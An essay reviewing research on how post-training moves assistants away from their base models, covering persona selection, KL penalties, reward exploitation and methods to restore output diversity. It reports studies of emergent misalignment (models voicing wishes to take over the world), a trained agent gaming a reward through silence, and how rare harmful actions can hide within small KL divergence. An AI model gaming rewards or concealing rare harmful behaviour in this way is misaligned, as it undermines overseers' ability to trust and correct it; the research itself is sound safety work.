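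Someone could defend the strict view by supposing that post-training is evidence for a story in which events turn out in the Assistant's favor. But if the hypotheses can include any such story, hardly any result would contradict the view. Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict view is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Current training methods further weaken the safety argument for staying close to a predictive model. Hubinger and colleagues' reason for counting reinforcement learning as conditioning applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which the Olmo 3 developers, among others, have dropped. Without the penalty, a model may still end up close to its base, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

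### The villains a base model knows

The opposite safety argument starts from the same picture of a base model that can write any character. Those characters include saboteurs and swindlers, and an assistant that stays close to the base model can still produce them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including unintended ones. Marks and colleagues report that early in post-training, AI assistants sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

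Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence for this concern. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, typically by completing a user's program with code that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when responding on topics unrelated to programming.

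The persona account explains this as inference about character. Suppose the odds are initially 10,000 to 1 against the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious character is twice as likely as an innocent one to slip in a security hole. Each such example doubles the odds of malice, so after fourteen examples they slightly favour it. But if the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, both characters are about equally likely to comply, so the examples leave the odds roughly unchanged.

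Researchers have tried this second version, called inoculation prompting. They trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, and the model no longer became broadly misaligned. This is hard to explain if the code itself caused the misalignment. But real models don't update as cleanly as the arithmetic suggests, and openly malicious answers are uncommon even in the misaligned models.

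Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in the misaligned versions. Adjusting this feature could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

One critic objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, so if the model had stayed harmless, one could have said it had learned to play a careless programmer. The reply is that many of the training examples look deliberate, and that the account predicts only an increase in malice. If malicious people wrote 1% of insecure code but only 0.01% of ordinary code, training on insecure code could make malicious answers a hundred times as common and still leave them rare.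 The critic's request for predictions made in advance is still reasonable. A model trained on archaic bird names went on to describe the 19th-century United States, and that result is harder to dismiss, as the critic partly conceded.

Defenders of staying close to the base model argue that the harm took a recognisable human form, so auditors know which features to watch for and developers can prevent it by changing the context of the training examples. Their opponents argue that a narrow set of examples brought out a villainous character because the base model already contained one. The evidence is compatible with both readings. But two versions of the training used the same code and had very different results, so how much a model's outputs change is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what the change implies about the model's character.

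Developers can also change the base distribution. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant behaved worse when its pretraining data contained more descriptions of badly behaved AIs, and better when it contained more descriptions of well-behaved ones. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories in which AIs behave admirably. Such changes make staying close to the base model more attractive, since it would then offer better characters to choose from.

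### How much harm fits in a small divergence

A developer who wants to stay close to the base model might treat a low KL divergence as a safety limit. But divergence is an average, and a rare action contributes little to it. Suppose a base model takes some harmful action once in a trillion responses, and the post-trained model takes it once in a thousand but is otherwise the same. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for such cases, with q as the old frequency and α as the new one:

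KL ≈ α ln(α/q)

Here the divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. Changing the chance of heads in a simulated coin toss from 50% to 60% produces about the same divergence. Yet an assistant that answers ten million requests a day would take the harmful action about 10,000 times daily.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that the share of unsafe responses to a fixed set of prompts can't change by more than √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure the divergence, so a small value during training doesn't limit unsafe behaviour in ordinary chats. The KL penalty also does little to prevent parameter changes, even large ones, that hardly affect the model's responses to the training prompts.

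Training will reinforce rare bad actions if the reward model greatly overrates them. Suppose the chance that a base model's response scores above t is 1/t². A model can raise its average reward by about 10 if it gives such responses in a fraction 10/t of cases. If t is 1,000, that is 1% of responses, and the divergence from the base model is about 0.09 nats. If t is 1,000,000, it is one response in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.00016 nats. The model then gains the same average reward while barely diverging from the base model, even if the high scores are all mistakes.

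This depends on extreme scores being relatively common, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If the chance of a score above t were instead e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats of KL divergence at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. For one model, they also searched for high-scoring text. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This failure also can't occur if the reward has a fixed maximum, as in a pass-or-fail check. Their result is therefore more a warning about future rewards than a description of current ones, though they also conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works despite flawed rewards.

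The penalty is also weak because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the base model is uncertain and gives it a tiny probability. A post-trained model that exactly matches the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how reinforcement learning could exploit this. They analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the rival takes 30 more bits to describe, it gets about a billionth of the original's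 weight. An agent can then switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, over its whole lifetime. More training data helps only by leaving more complicated events as the ones still unseen, and their complexity grows extremely slowly.

They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and they trained an agent to write the teacher's side, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

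When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because once the transcript contained several, the base model predicted more. In comparisons by GPT-3.5, the base model's teacher beat the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Switching to behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations uses about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the base model.

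When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence. The experiment produced nothing worse than a rude teacher, and the theory describes a far more careful reasoner than any current language model. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can use a modest divergence to move a base model into a simple, unwanted pattern and then stay in it with little further divergence.

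Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses about people, and when those hypotheses conflict, the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. They don't reject KL divergence itself, because a finite divergence guarantees that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible, and they show that total variation distance, another common measure, behaves worse.

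A strong penalty can also hold back safety training. *Safety Instincts* (2025) tried several penalty strengths while training models to resist harmful requests.

| β | Attacks resisted (%) | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7 | Reasoning score down 5.6 points, programming score down 3.7 |
| 0.005 | 98.3 | Best general scores |
| 0.01 | 93.6 | Not the best general scores |

The penalty's main benefit here was protecting general ability. *Safety Instincts* suggests that the model with the weakest penalty had overfitted to refusing. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that, up to a threshold, models that moved further from the reference during safety training were safer after later fine-tuning. Because a reference model may already be an assistant, these results don't directly measure distance from a base distribution, but they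 do count against the assumption that less change always means more safety.

### When training outgrows every known character

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay written in response to the persona selection model, accepts the model as roughly true but argues that it still can't make a superintelligence safe, because no superintelligence wrote any of the training data. A language model that becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning will therefore have to go beyond every character it has learned.

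The essay's author describes a possible mechanism in the discussion that followed. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem range from ordinary human reasoning to reasoning better than almost anyone's. The parts of the network that learned to predict people contribute more to the ordinary attempts, because the training data contain many examples at that level. Rewarding the best attempts therefore weakens those parts and strengthens newer ones. If this training continues long enough, the Assistant's values could drift away from anything human.

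One commenter replied that the traits developers reinforce throughout post-training should mostly persist. On this view, the new parts improve reasoning in particular subjects without setting goals, and developers can alternate this training with further work on the model's character. The commenter did worry that rewarding relentless problem-solving might strengthen the fictional character most associated with it, the paperclip maximiser. Others pointed to benevolent superintelligences in fiction, such as those in Iain Banks's Culture novels. The author answered that a novelist's idea of a superintelligence still comes from a human mind, so imitating it wouldn't produce an actual superintelligence. Another reply was that developers could aim for trustworthy, human-level AI safety researchers and leave the harder problem to them, which the essay's argument doesn't rule out.

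Neither side has tested its claims about heavy training. Yue and colleagues found that small models mostly stayed within their base models' range, which makes the persona account plausible for training on that scale. But this is weak evidence about runs designed to go much further.

*How does reinforcement learning affect models* relies on evidence that, under enough pressure from reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful guide to how it reaches its answers. If training only selected among human-like personas, the reasoning should stay broadly human. The post allows that weak reinforcement learning may still look like persona selection.

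Marks and colleagues leave open what their account predicts here. If the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts, the reasoning should stay readable, but if it is only a calculation for producing the Assistant's answer, it doesn't have to. Because the account allows both outcomes, this objection doesn't refute it, but the account is also less useful to a developer who wants to know whether heavy training is safe. Their analogy also allows for large changes. They compare the reuse of personas to the way evolution adapted one ancestral forelimb for different purposes, and a bat's wing doesn't look much like the limb it came from.

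*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) raises the testable question of how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can understand by interrogating its base model. Repeating the test as developers use more reinforcement learning would show whether the base model remains a useful guide. If it explained less and less of the behaviour, developers would have reason to stop relying on its familiar characters well before anyone built a superintelligence.

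## Which properties to keep for which requests, and whether training can keep them

A third position, between these two, is that developers could keep a property of the base distribution wherever the reward gives no reason to change it, and depart from the base distribution everywhere else. The optimum under a KL penalty already has this form, but the penalty applies the same β to every request, whereas a person applying the rule can consider what the reward is meant to measure for each kind of request. Almost nobody would object to the general rule, so disagreements appear only when people apply it to particular requests.

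### Six requests

The table shows which senses of fidelity should hold for each of six requests.

| Request | Closeness to the base model | Calibration | Diversity | Breadth as a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncertain factual question | No | Yes | No | No |
| A roll of a fair die | No | Yes, to the stated odds | Yes, across rolls | No |
| An idea for a story | Only in the choice of subject | No | Yes | Only if the user wants a particular voice |
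| Simulated survey answers | Only where it matches real people | Yes, to the population | Yes, in proportion | Yes |
| The rest of a hateful post | No | No | No | Disputed |
| A long coding task | No | Yes | Across separate attempts | No |

Suppose a user asks whether a bridge opened before 1900, and the model's best estimate is an 80% chance that it did. Both sides want the model to answer "Probably" every time, so variety between answers has no value here. They differ only over whether the 80% should come from the base model or from further training on questions with known answers. That training is possible only where someone has such questions.

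The die roll is a problem for the intermediate rule. A reward model that scores one roll at a time has no basis for scoring a three above a five, so under the rule the base model's probabilities should stay unchanged. But those probabilities reflect what people write about dice, and characters in stories may roll sixes more often than a fair die would. If the base model gives six a probability of 25%, an assistant faithful to it will roll too many sixes. Whenever a user states a distribution, such as the one-in-six chance implied by a request for a fair die, the assistant should match that distribution instead of the base model's.

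The rule works better for story ideas. Readers may prefer a well-told story to a clumsy one, but they have little reason to prefer dragons to lighthouse keepers in general. The assistant should therefore write better than the base model and still choose among as many subjects. Defenders and critics of fidelity disagree about the proportions. If 30% of the base model's stories are about families and 1% are about beekeepers, a defender would keep those shares. A critic would question why the shares should follow web text, and would rather give every good idea a similar chance. The critic can also cite Shypula and colleagues' finding that post-training increases the number of different usable outputs, at least for short programs.

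Simulated survey answers need the most fidelity, but to the human population being simulated rather than to the base model. Base models play individual respondents better than assistants do, but their totals are often no closer to the real ones than if every answer option got an equal share. Karouzos and colleagues argue that learning from only two other models, as Olmo 3 Think did, can't convey the range of perspectives that contested questions need. A critic of fidelity would fix this by training on real survey answers, but a defender would reply that researchers often simulate a group precisely because they have no answers from it.

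When a user pastes in the start of a hateful post and asks for the rest, the most faithful continuation is more hatred. This is the clearest case for departing from the base distribution. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tested three base models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes harassment and misinformation. The base models complied with 41% to 55% of the requests, compared with 4% to 23% for the assistants built on them.

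Whether post-training should remove a model's ability to produce hateful text remains in dispute. A moderator who wants test cases for a filter needs realistic hateful posts, and a model that can't predict them may also be worse at recognising them. The reward justifies stopping the Assistant from producing such text for anyone who asks, but not erasing what the model knows about it. A critic of fidelity may answer that a determined user can extract whatever the model still knows, and that moderators could use a separate model.

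Success in a long coding task means passing the tests, so there is no reason to keep the base model's rate of mistakes. The agent needs calibration, but it also needs to vary its attempts, because repeating a failed repair is useless. *Anchored Policy Optimization* reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can remove this variety, because rewarding correct answers concentrates the model on one strategy and penalising mistakes strengthens whichever strategy is already dominant. Each round narrows the range further, until a valid strategy is out of reach. If coding agents narrow in the same way, their developers have a practical reason to preserve strategies that the current reward seldom reinforces.

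The coding task also shows a second weakness in the rule. Tests don't measure readability, so the rule would leave it at the level of the average programmer in the training data, when a user would rather have it improved. A reward may ignore a property because nobody thought to measure it, and in that case the base model's version is a fallback, with no particular reason to think it's right.

### Training a model to follow stated odds

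*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studies the die-roll problem in 12 assistants of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The paper uses "calibration" to mean a match between a model's samples and a requested distribution, not accurate confidence about facts.

Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. The prompts covered 24 families of distributions, and the researchers held back 12 more for testing, including a choice between six outcomes with stated probabilities.

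They compared two training methods. The simpler one draws answers from the distribution and trains on them as ordinary text, so the model sees the same prompt many times with different answers. The other calculates the target probability of every next token and trains the model to reduce the KL divergence between these targets and its own probabilities. For example, suppose the possible answers are 7, 10, 11 and 12, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each digit is one token. The first token should be 7 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. After a 1, the next token should be 0 half the time, 1 a third of the time and 2 a sixth of the time.

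On the unfamiliar families, both methods reduced the error in the models' samples by a median factor of between two and four. No temperature setting for the original models gave both valid answers and an equally good fit. The second method had a median training time of under two minutes on four GPUs.

The training used only numbers, but some of the improvement carried over to words. Baldelli and colleagues tried 102 open requests, such as naming a random city or animal. Before training, Qwen3-14B put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After training, it spread that 90% over an average of 536 first tokens with the token-by-token method and 194 with the simpler one. In 100 samples per request, the model gave about 11 different answers before training and 49 after training with the token-by-token method. The share of different answers rose for eight of the 12 models, but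 fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model.

Arithmetic scores fell the most. Under strict marking, the average GSM8K score across the 12 models fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with the token-by-token method and to 0.41 with the simpler one. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through problems. The effect on performance varied by model, and Qwen3-14B's overall score on a group of standard tests rose.

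More variety sometimes came with worse answers. When asked for the single best car to buy in 2023, the original GPT-OSS-20B could suggest a sensible hybrid, but one of the retrained versions suggested a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", which doesn't exist. On a benchmark that rewards answers for being both different and good, this model became more varied but less useful, though most of the others improved.

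How well a model predicts other people's documents bears on its breadth as a simulator, and assistants usually predict them less well than their base models do. The token-by-token training also affected this ability as a side effect: 11 of the 12 assistants predicted ordinary text from seven collections as well as before or slightly better. The experiment didn't include the assistants' pretrained versions, so it can't show how much of the original ability came back. But it does show that further training away from an assistant's current distribution can make that distribution broader without making it a worse model of text.

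For an actual die roll, an assistant that can run a program should call a random number generator, which takes less compute and is exact. Baldelli and colleagues think their method is mainly useful for requests that only imply a distribution and have too many possible answers to list. They tested one such case by asking models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. Among the questions in a usable format, the balance improved for most models. But under the token-by-token method, GPT-OSS-20B's share of usable questions dropped from 100% to 21%.

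### Keeping the subjects and changing the writing

Stories have no stated distribution to train towards, so methods for preserving their variety need a target from elsewhere. Changing how Olmo 3 generated its answers did little to restore lost variety on most tasks, which suggests changing the training or the weights instead.

Springer and colleagues start from an idea close to the intermediate position. They split the choice of a response into two steps:

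p(response | prompt) = Σ p(subject | prompt) × p(response | prompt, subject)

The sum is over possible subjects, meaning things like topic, setting and characters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both factors, so a model that learns good prose from stories about enchanted gardens also learns to write about enchanted gardens more often. Springer and colleagues want the first factor, how likely each subject is, to come from pretraining and the second, how the model writes about it, to come from fine-tuning. A KL penalty can't separate the two because it penalizes every kind of change alike.

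Their method, annotation-anchored training, makes the subject visible as text:

1. Before pretraining, another language model labels each passage with short tags, such as a location or a topic, and the developers insert the tags in front of the passage. The base model then learns to predict tags as well as prose.
2. For fine-tuning, they tag each example response in the same way. The model trains on the prompt, the tags and the response, but only the response counts towards the loss. Nothing directly pushes the model towards the narrow range of tags in the fine-tuning data.
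3. When a user makes a request, the model first writes tags and then a response to fit them. The user sees only the response.

Variety in the next table is the average entropy of eight labelled features of the stories, the same measure as in their study of model size. The last column shows how much of the variety lost in ordinary SFT the new method kept, as a share of that loss.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share saved |
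|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

For the largest model, the loss shrank from 1.68 to 0.26, which is why the paper claims six times less collapse. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it shrank by a factor of only 2.3. Tags and responses share the same weights, so training on responses may still shift the tags a little, which could explain what the smaller models lost.

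Both unusual parts of the method were necessary. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the tags and wrote its response directly, its score fell to 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT. The new fine-tuning also gave little benefit to a model without annotated pretraining. Springer and colleagues also varied how diverse the fine-tuning stories were. With their method, the variety of characters in the output hardly depended on how many kinds of character the stories contained, and the variety of topics depended on the stories much less than usual.

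Scores on standard tests were close to those after ordinary SFT. The 2.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on a group of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% for SFT, and scored 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4%. Its stories were also more varied at a given level of judged quality. But the models are small and their stories are odd; one published example opens in a world where the crime rate has soared, "followed by a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

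The larger drawback is that developers have to tag the pretraining data and train a new base model on it, so the method can't repair an existing assistant. The experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, while current assistants go on to preference training and reinforcement learning. In those later stages, a reward that favours certain subjects could narrow the range of tags unless developers also protected them there.

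Springer and colleagues recommend tags for choices that the prompt leaves open and that should vary between samples. In mathematics, they suggest, a tag might name a proof strategy but shouldn't name the answer. Using tags this way also helps make the intermediate position precise, because the developer must list the choices worth protecting. However, it doesn't protect things that nobody has thought of, as a general penalty does.

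### Putting base layers back

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) presents a method for restoring variety to existing assistants without any training. An assistant processes text through the same stack of layers as its base model, but with altered weights. The method replaces the weights in an unbroken run of the assistant's layers with the base model's.

The main difficulty is choosing the layers. Testing every possible run of consecutive layers on stories would be slow and depend on subjective ratings, so the researchers used requests such as "a random integer in the range [0, 5]". The total probability that a model gives to the six valid answers measures how well it follows the instruction. The entropy among those six answers measures variety and is at most ln 6 (about 1.79 nats). The researchers picked the run that gave the most variety while keeping at least 90%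 of the assistant's score for valid answers. The search took an hour or less on one GPU and selected six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

Restoring layers chosen with random digits and letters also worked for creative writing. Averaged over poems, stories and jokes, diversity rose by 42.5% and judged quality fell by 2.1%. Stories lost the most quality, at 3.0%. Blending all the weights of the two models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3% and lowering quality by 6.0%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect. Both results suggest that the narrowing is concentrated in certain layers.

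On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park, the restored models covered far more of the possible answers. Precision, the share of responses that were correct, fell by 1.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that restored models solved more GSM8K problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. They tested each model family only on problems that its assistant had failed when always choosing the most likely token. Almost any change to a model will help at least a little on problems the original failed, so the first-attempt gain is weak evidence of better accuracy in general.

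The method restores some of the base model's layers, and the results show that this partial return can be worthwhile. But a restored layer brings back everything the base model did there, including unwanted behavior, and the tests didn't include harmful requests. It is also unclear whether narrowing is concentrated in consecutive layers in models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Recovering missing answers from the base model

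Samuel and colleagues take ideas from the base model and have the assistant do the writing. They began with Qwen3-4B's lack of variety. When they asked it ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, it described ten translucent child spirits with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith. Preference training on the assistant's own answers can't reward a different idea, such as a stone spider, if the assistant never proposes it.

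For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, they sampled 16 responses from the assistant and 16 from its base model. The assistant then rewrote the base model's responses in its own style while trying to keep the content. Next, the researchers removed unsafe responses and those that a reward model scored well below the assistant's average. Each remaining response got a diversity score:

diversity = 1 − similarity to the most similar other response

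A response scores 0.1 if its similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.9, and 0.6 if that similarity is 0.4. An original idea that turns up twice can therefore score as badly as a cliché that turns up twenty times.

Finally, they paired responses with similar reward scores, labelled the more unusual response in each pair as preferred, and trained the assistant on these pairs with ordinary DPO. Because the two responses were about equally good, the training mostly encouraged variety. The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten samples, the share of prompts on which the model followed checkable instructions, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

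| Model | Distinct answers: base | Assistant | Retrained | Instructions obeyed: assistant | Retrained | Harmful requests: assistant | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 82.3% | 84.3% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 74.3% | 68.4% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

The number of distinct answers rose by 134%, 33% and 44%, closing between 55% and 72% of the gap between assistant and base model. The change also made Llama follow fewer instructions. Qwen's average score on a conversation test fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, a drop that could be due to chance. The reductions in harmful responses were also small compared with the margins of error, so the cautious conclusion is that safety didn't get worse.

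That result matters because the new ideas came from models that complied with about half of the harmful requests. A competing method gives more weight to diverse human-written responses during DPO. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, it produced more distinct answers (6.8 compared with 5.9), but the model followed only 57% of instructions, compared with 82%, and 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 8%.

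In tests on Olmo 3, choosing pairs at random instead of by diversity removed nearly all the benefit, while skipping the rewriting step removed less than half. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten responses per model and judged that only 70% of the Qwen assistant's had at least partly kept the original topic. In the rest, the assistant had presumably replaced the base model's idea with one of its own.

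Samuel and colleagues warn against using the method on factual questions, where it could teach a model to prefer unusual wrong answers. A developer therefore still has to sort requests by kind before applying it. They used only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained small add-on modules instead of the full networks.

### Varied settings, the same story

These results show that a small model can be both a competent assistant and more varied than usual, by the measures the researchers chose. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, questions whether such measures capture the variety that readers care about. It examines the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening it uses. Variety in both collapsed even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity.

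A typical measurement could miss this sameness. Suppose one story is about a fisherman in Norway and another is about a surgeon in Lagos, but both start with a quiet morning, move through a loss and end in hopeful acceptance. A program that compares their meaning will rate them as quite different because their words, places and characters differ, but someone who reads thirty such stories will feel that they are all alike.

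This objection applies to the three methods to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between whole texts, which mixes all these features together. Springer and colleagues included narrative structure among their eight labels but averaged over all eight, so the average could rise even if structure became more uniform. Samuel and colleagues counted functionally different answers and acknowledge that their results don't cover style or variety in long creative works. One of their retrained model's new monsters, the Gloomshard, still has a backstory about "the desperate silence of a lost child".

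*Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that studies of sameness mostly count repeated words or measure distances between texts, without specifying which properties of a narrative are worth preserving. It proposes theme, emotion and style, and finds that post-training reduces variation in all three.

The workshop paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data contain implicit signals that training exploits and amplifies. Suppose the people comparing stories slightly prefer hopeful endings. The reward model learns to score those endings higher, though nobody intended it to, and a small gap in reward can become a large difference in how often they appear. This is a problem for the intermediate position, which protects whatever the reward neither favours nor penalises, because a developer may believe that the reward concerns only prose quality when it also favours one kind of ending.

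Taking story ideas from the base model might not preserve bleak endings. If the reward model gives bleak endings low scores, the quality filter will discard those stories before anyone measures diversity. The assistant may also add hopeful endings when it rewrites the stories. Checking for either effect would require labelling the endings before and after each step.

A different approach is to change the base model first. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on creative writing chosen for its varied styles and narratives. It then applies only part of a change to the model's weights, enough to recover instruction-following without losing the new variety, and finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards diverse output. This method aims to widen the original base distribution rather than to match it. But reinforcement learning will increase whatever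 the diversity reward measures, and it won't preserve a story's emotional arc if the reward can't measure it.

### Offering both models

If one model can't suit all six requests, a developer could release two. The alignment researcher who defended answering "Probably" suggested in 2022 that OpenAI offer the base model alongside the assistant and keep improving the assistant, so that people outside research would have fewer and fewer reasons to use the base model. The researcher gave two reasons to offer the base model besides its uses for varied samples and plausible continuations. Each model will do better on some tasks more or less by accident, even if one is better on average, and scientists may want to study a model that only predicts text.

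This would help with some of the six requests. A survey researcher could use the base model to play respondents and the assistant to estimate percentages. A programmer would never need the base model. This arrangement would do little for someone who wants a story idea, because that user wants the base model's range and the assistant's writing in the same reply. In Samuel and colleagues' tests, base models followed checkable instructions on only 9% to 35% of prompts, so most people would find them hard to use.

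Safety is the strongest objection to making base models available. A company that trains its assistant to refuse the hateful-post request might not want to sell access to a base model that complies. If the company serves the base model itself, it could filter the output or restrict who uses it, but nobody can enforce those limits once the weights are public. The counterargument is that researchers need base models to find out what post-training does. For example, people outside a company can repeat the coin-flip experiment only on a model whose base version is available.

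Software could also combine the two models so that users don't have to choose between them. Samuel and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues (2025) that switches between a base model and an assistant from one token to the next. This requires extra computation for every response, whereas retraining the assistant on recovered answers uses the base model only once.

Several developers have made both versions public. The experiments published in 2026 used base models from Alibaba (Qwen), the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo), Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma). Those models came out in 2024 and 2025, so some of the four developers may no longer release base versions of their newest systems.

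Restoring layers requires the base model's weights, and recovering missing answers requires samples from the base model. If the base model isn't available to outsiders, only the assistant's developer can use these methods.
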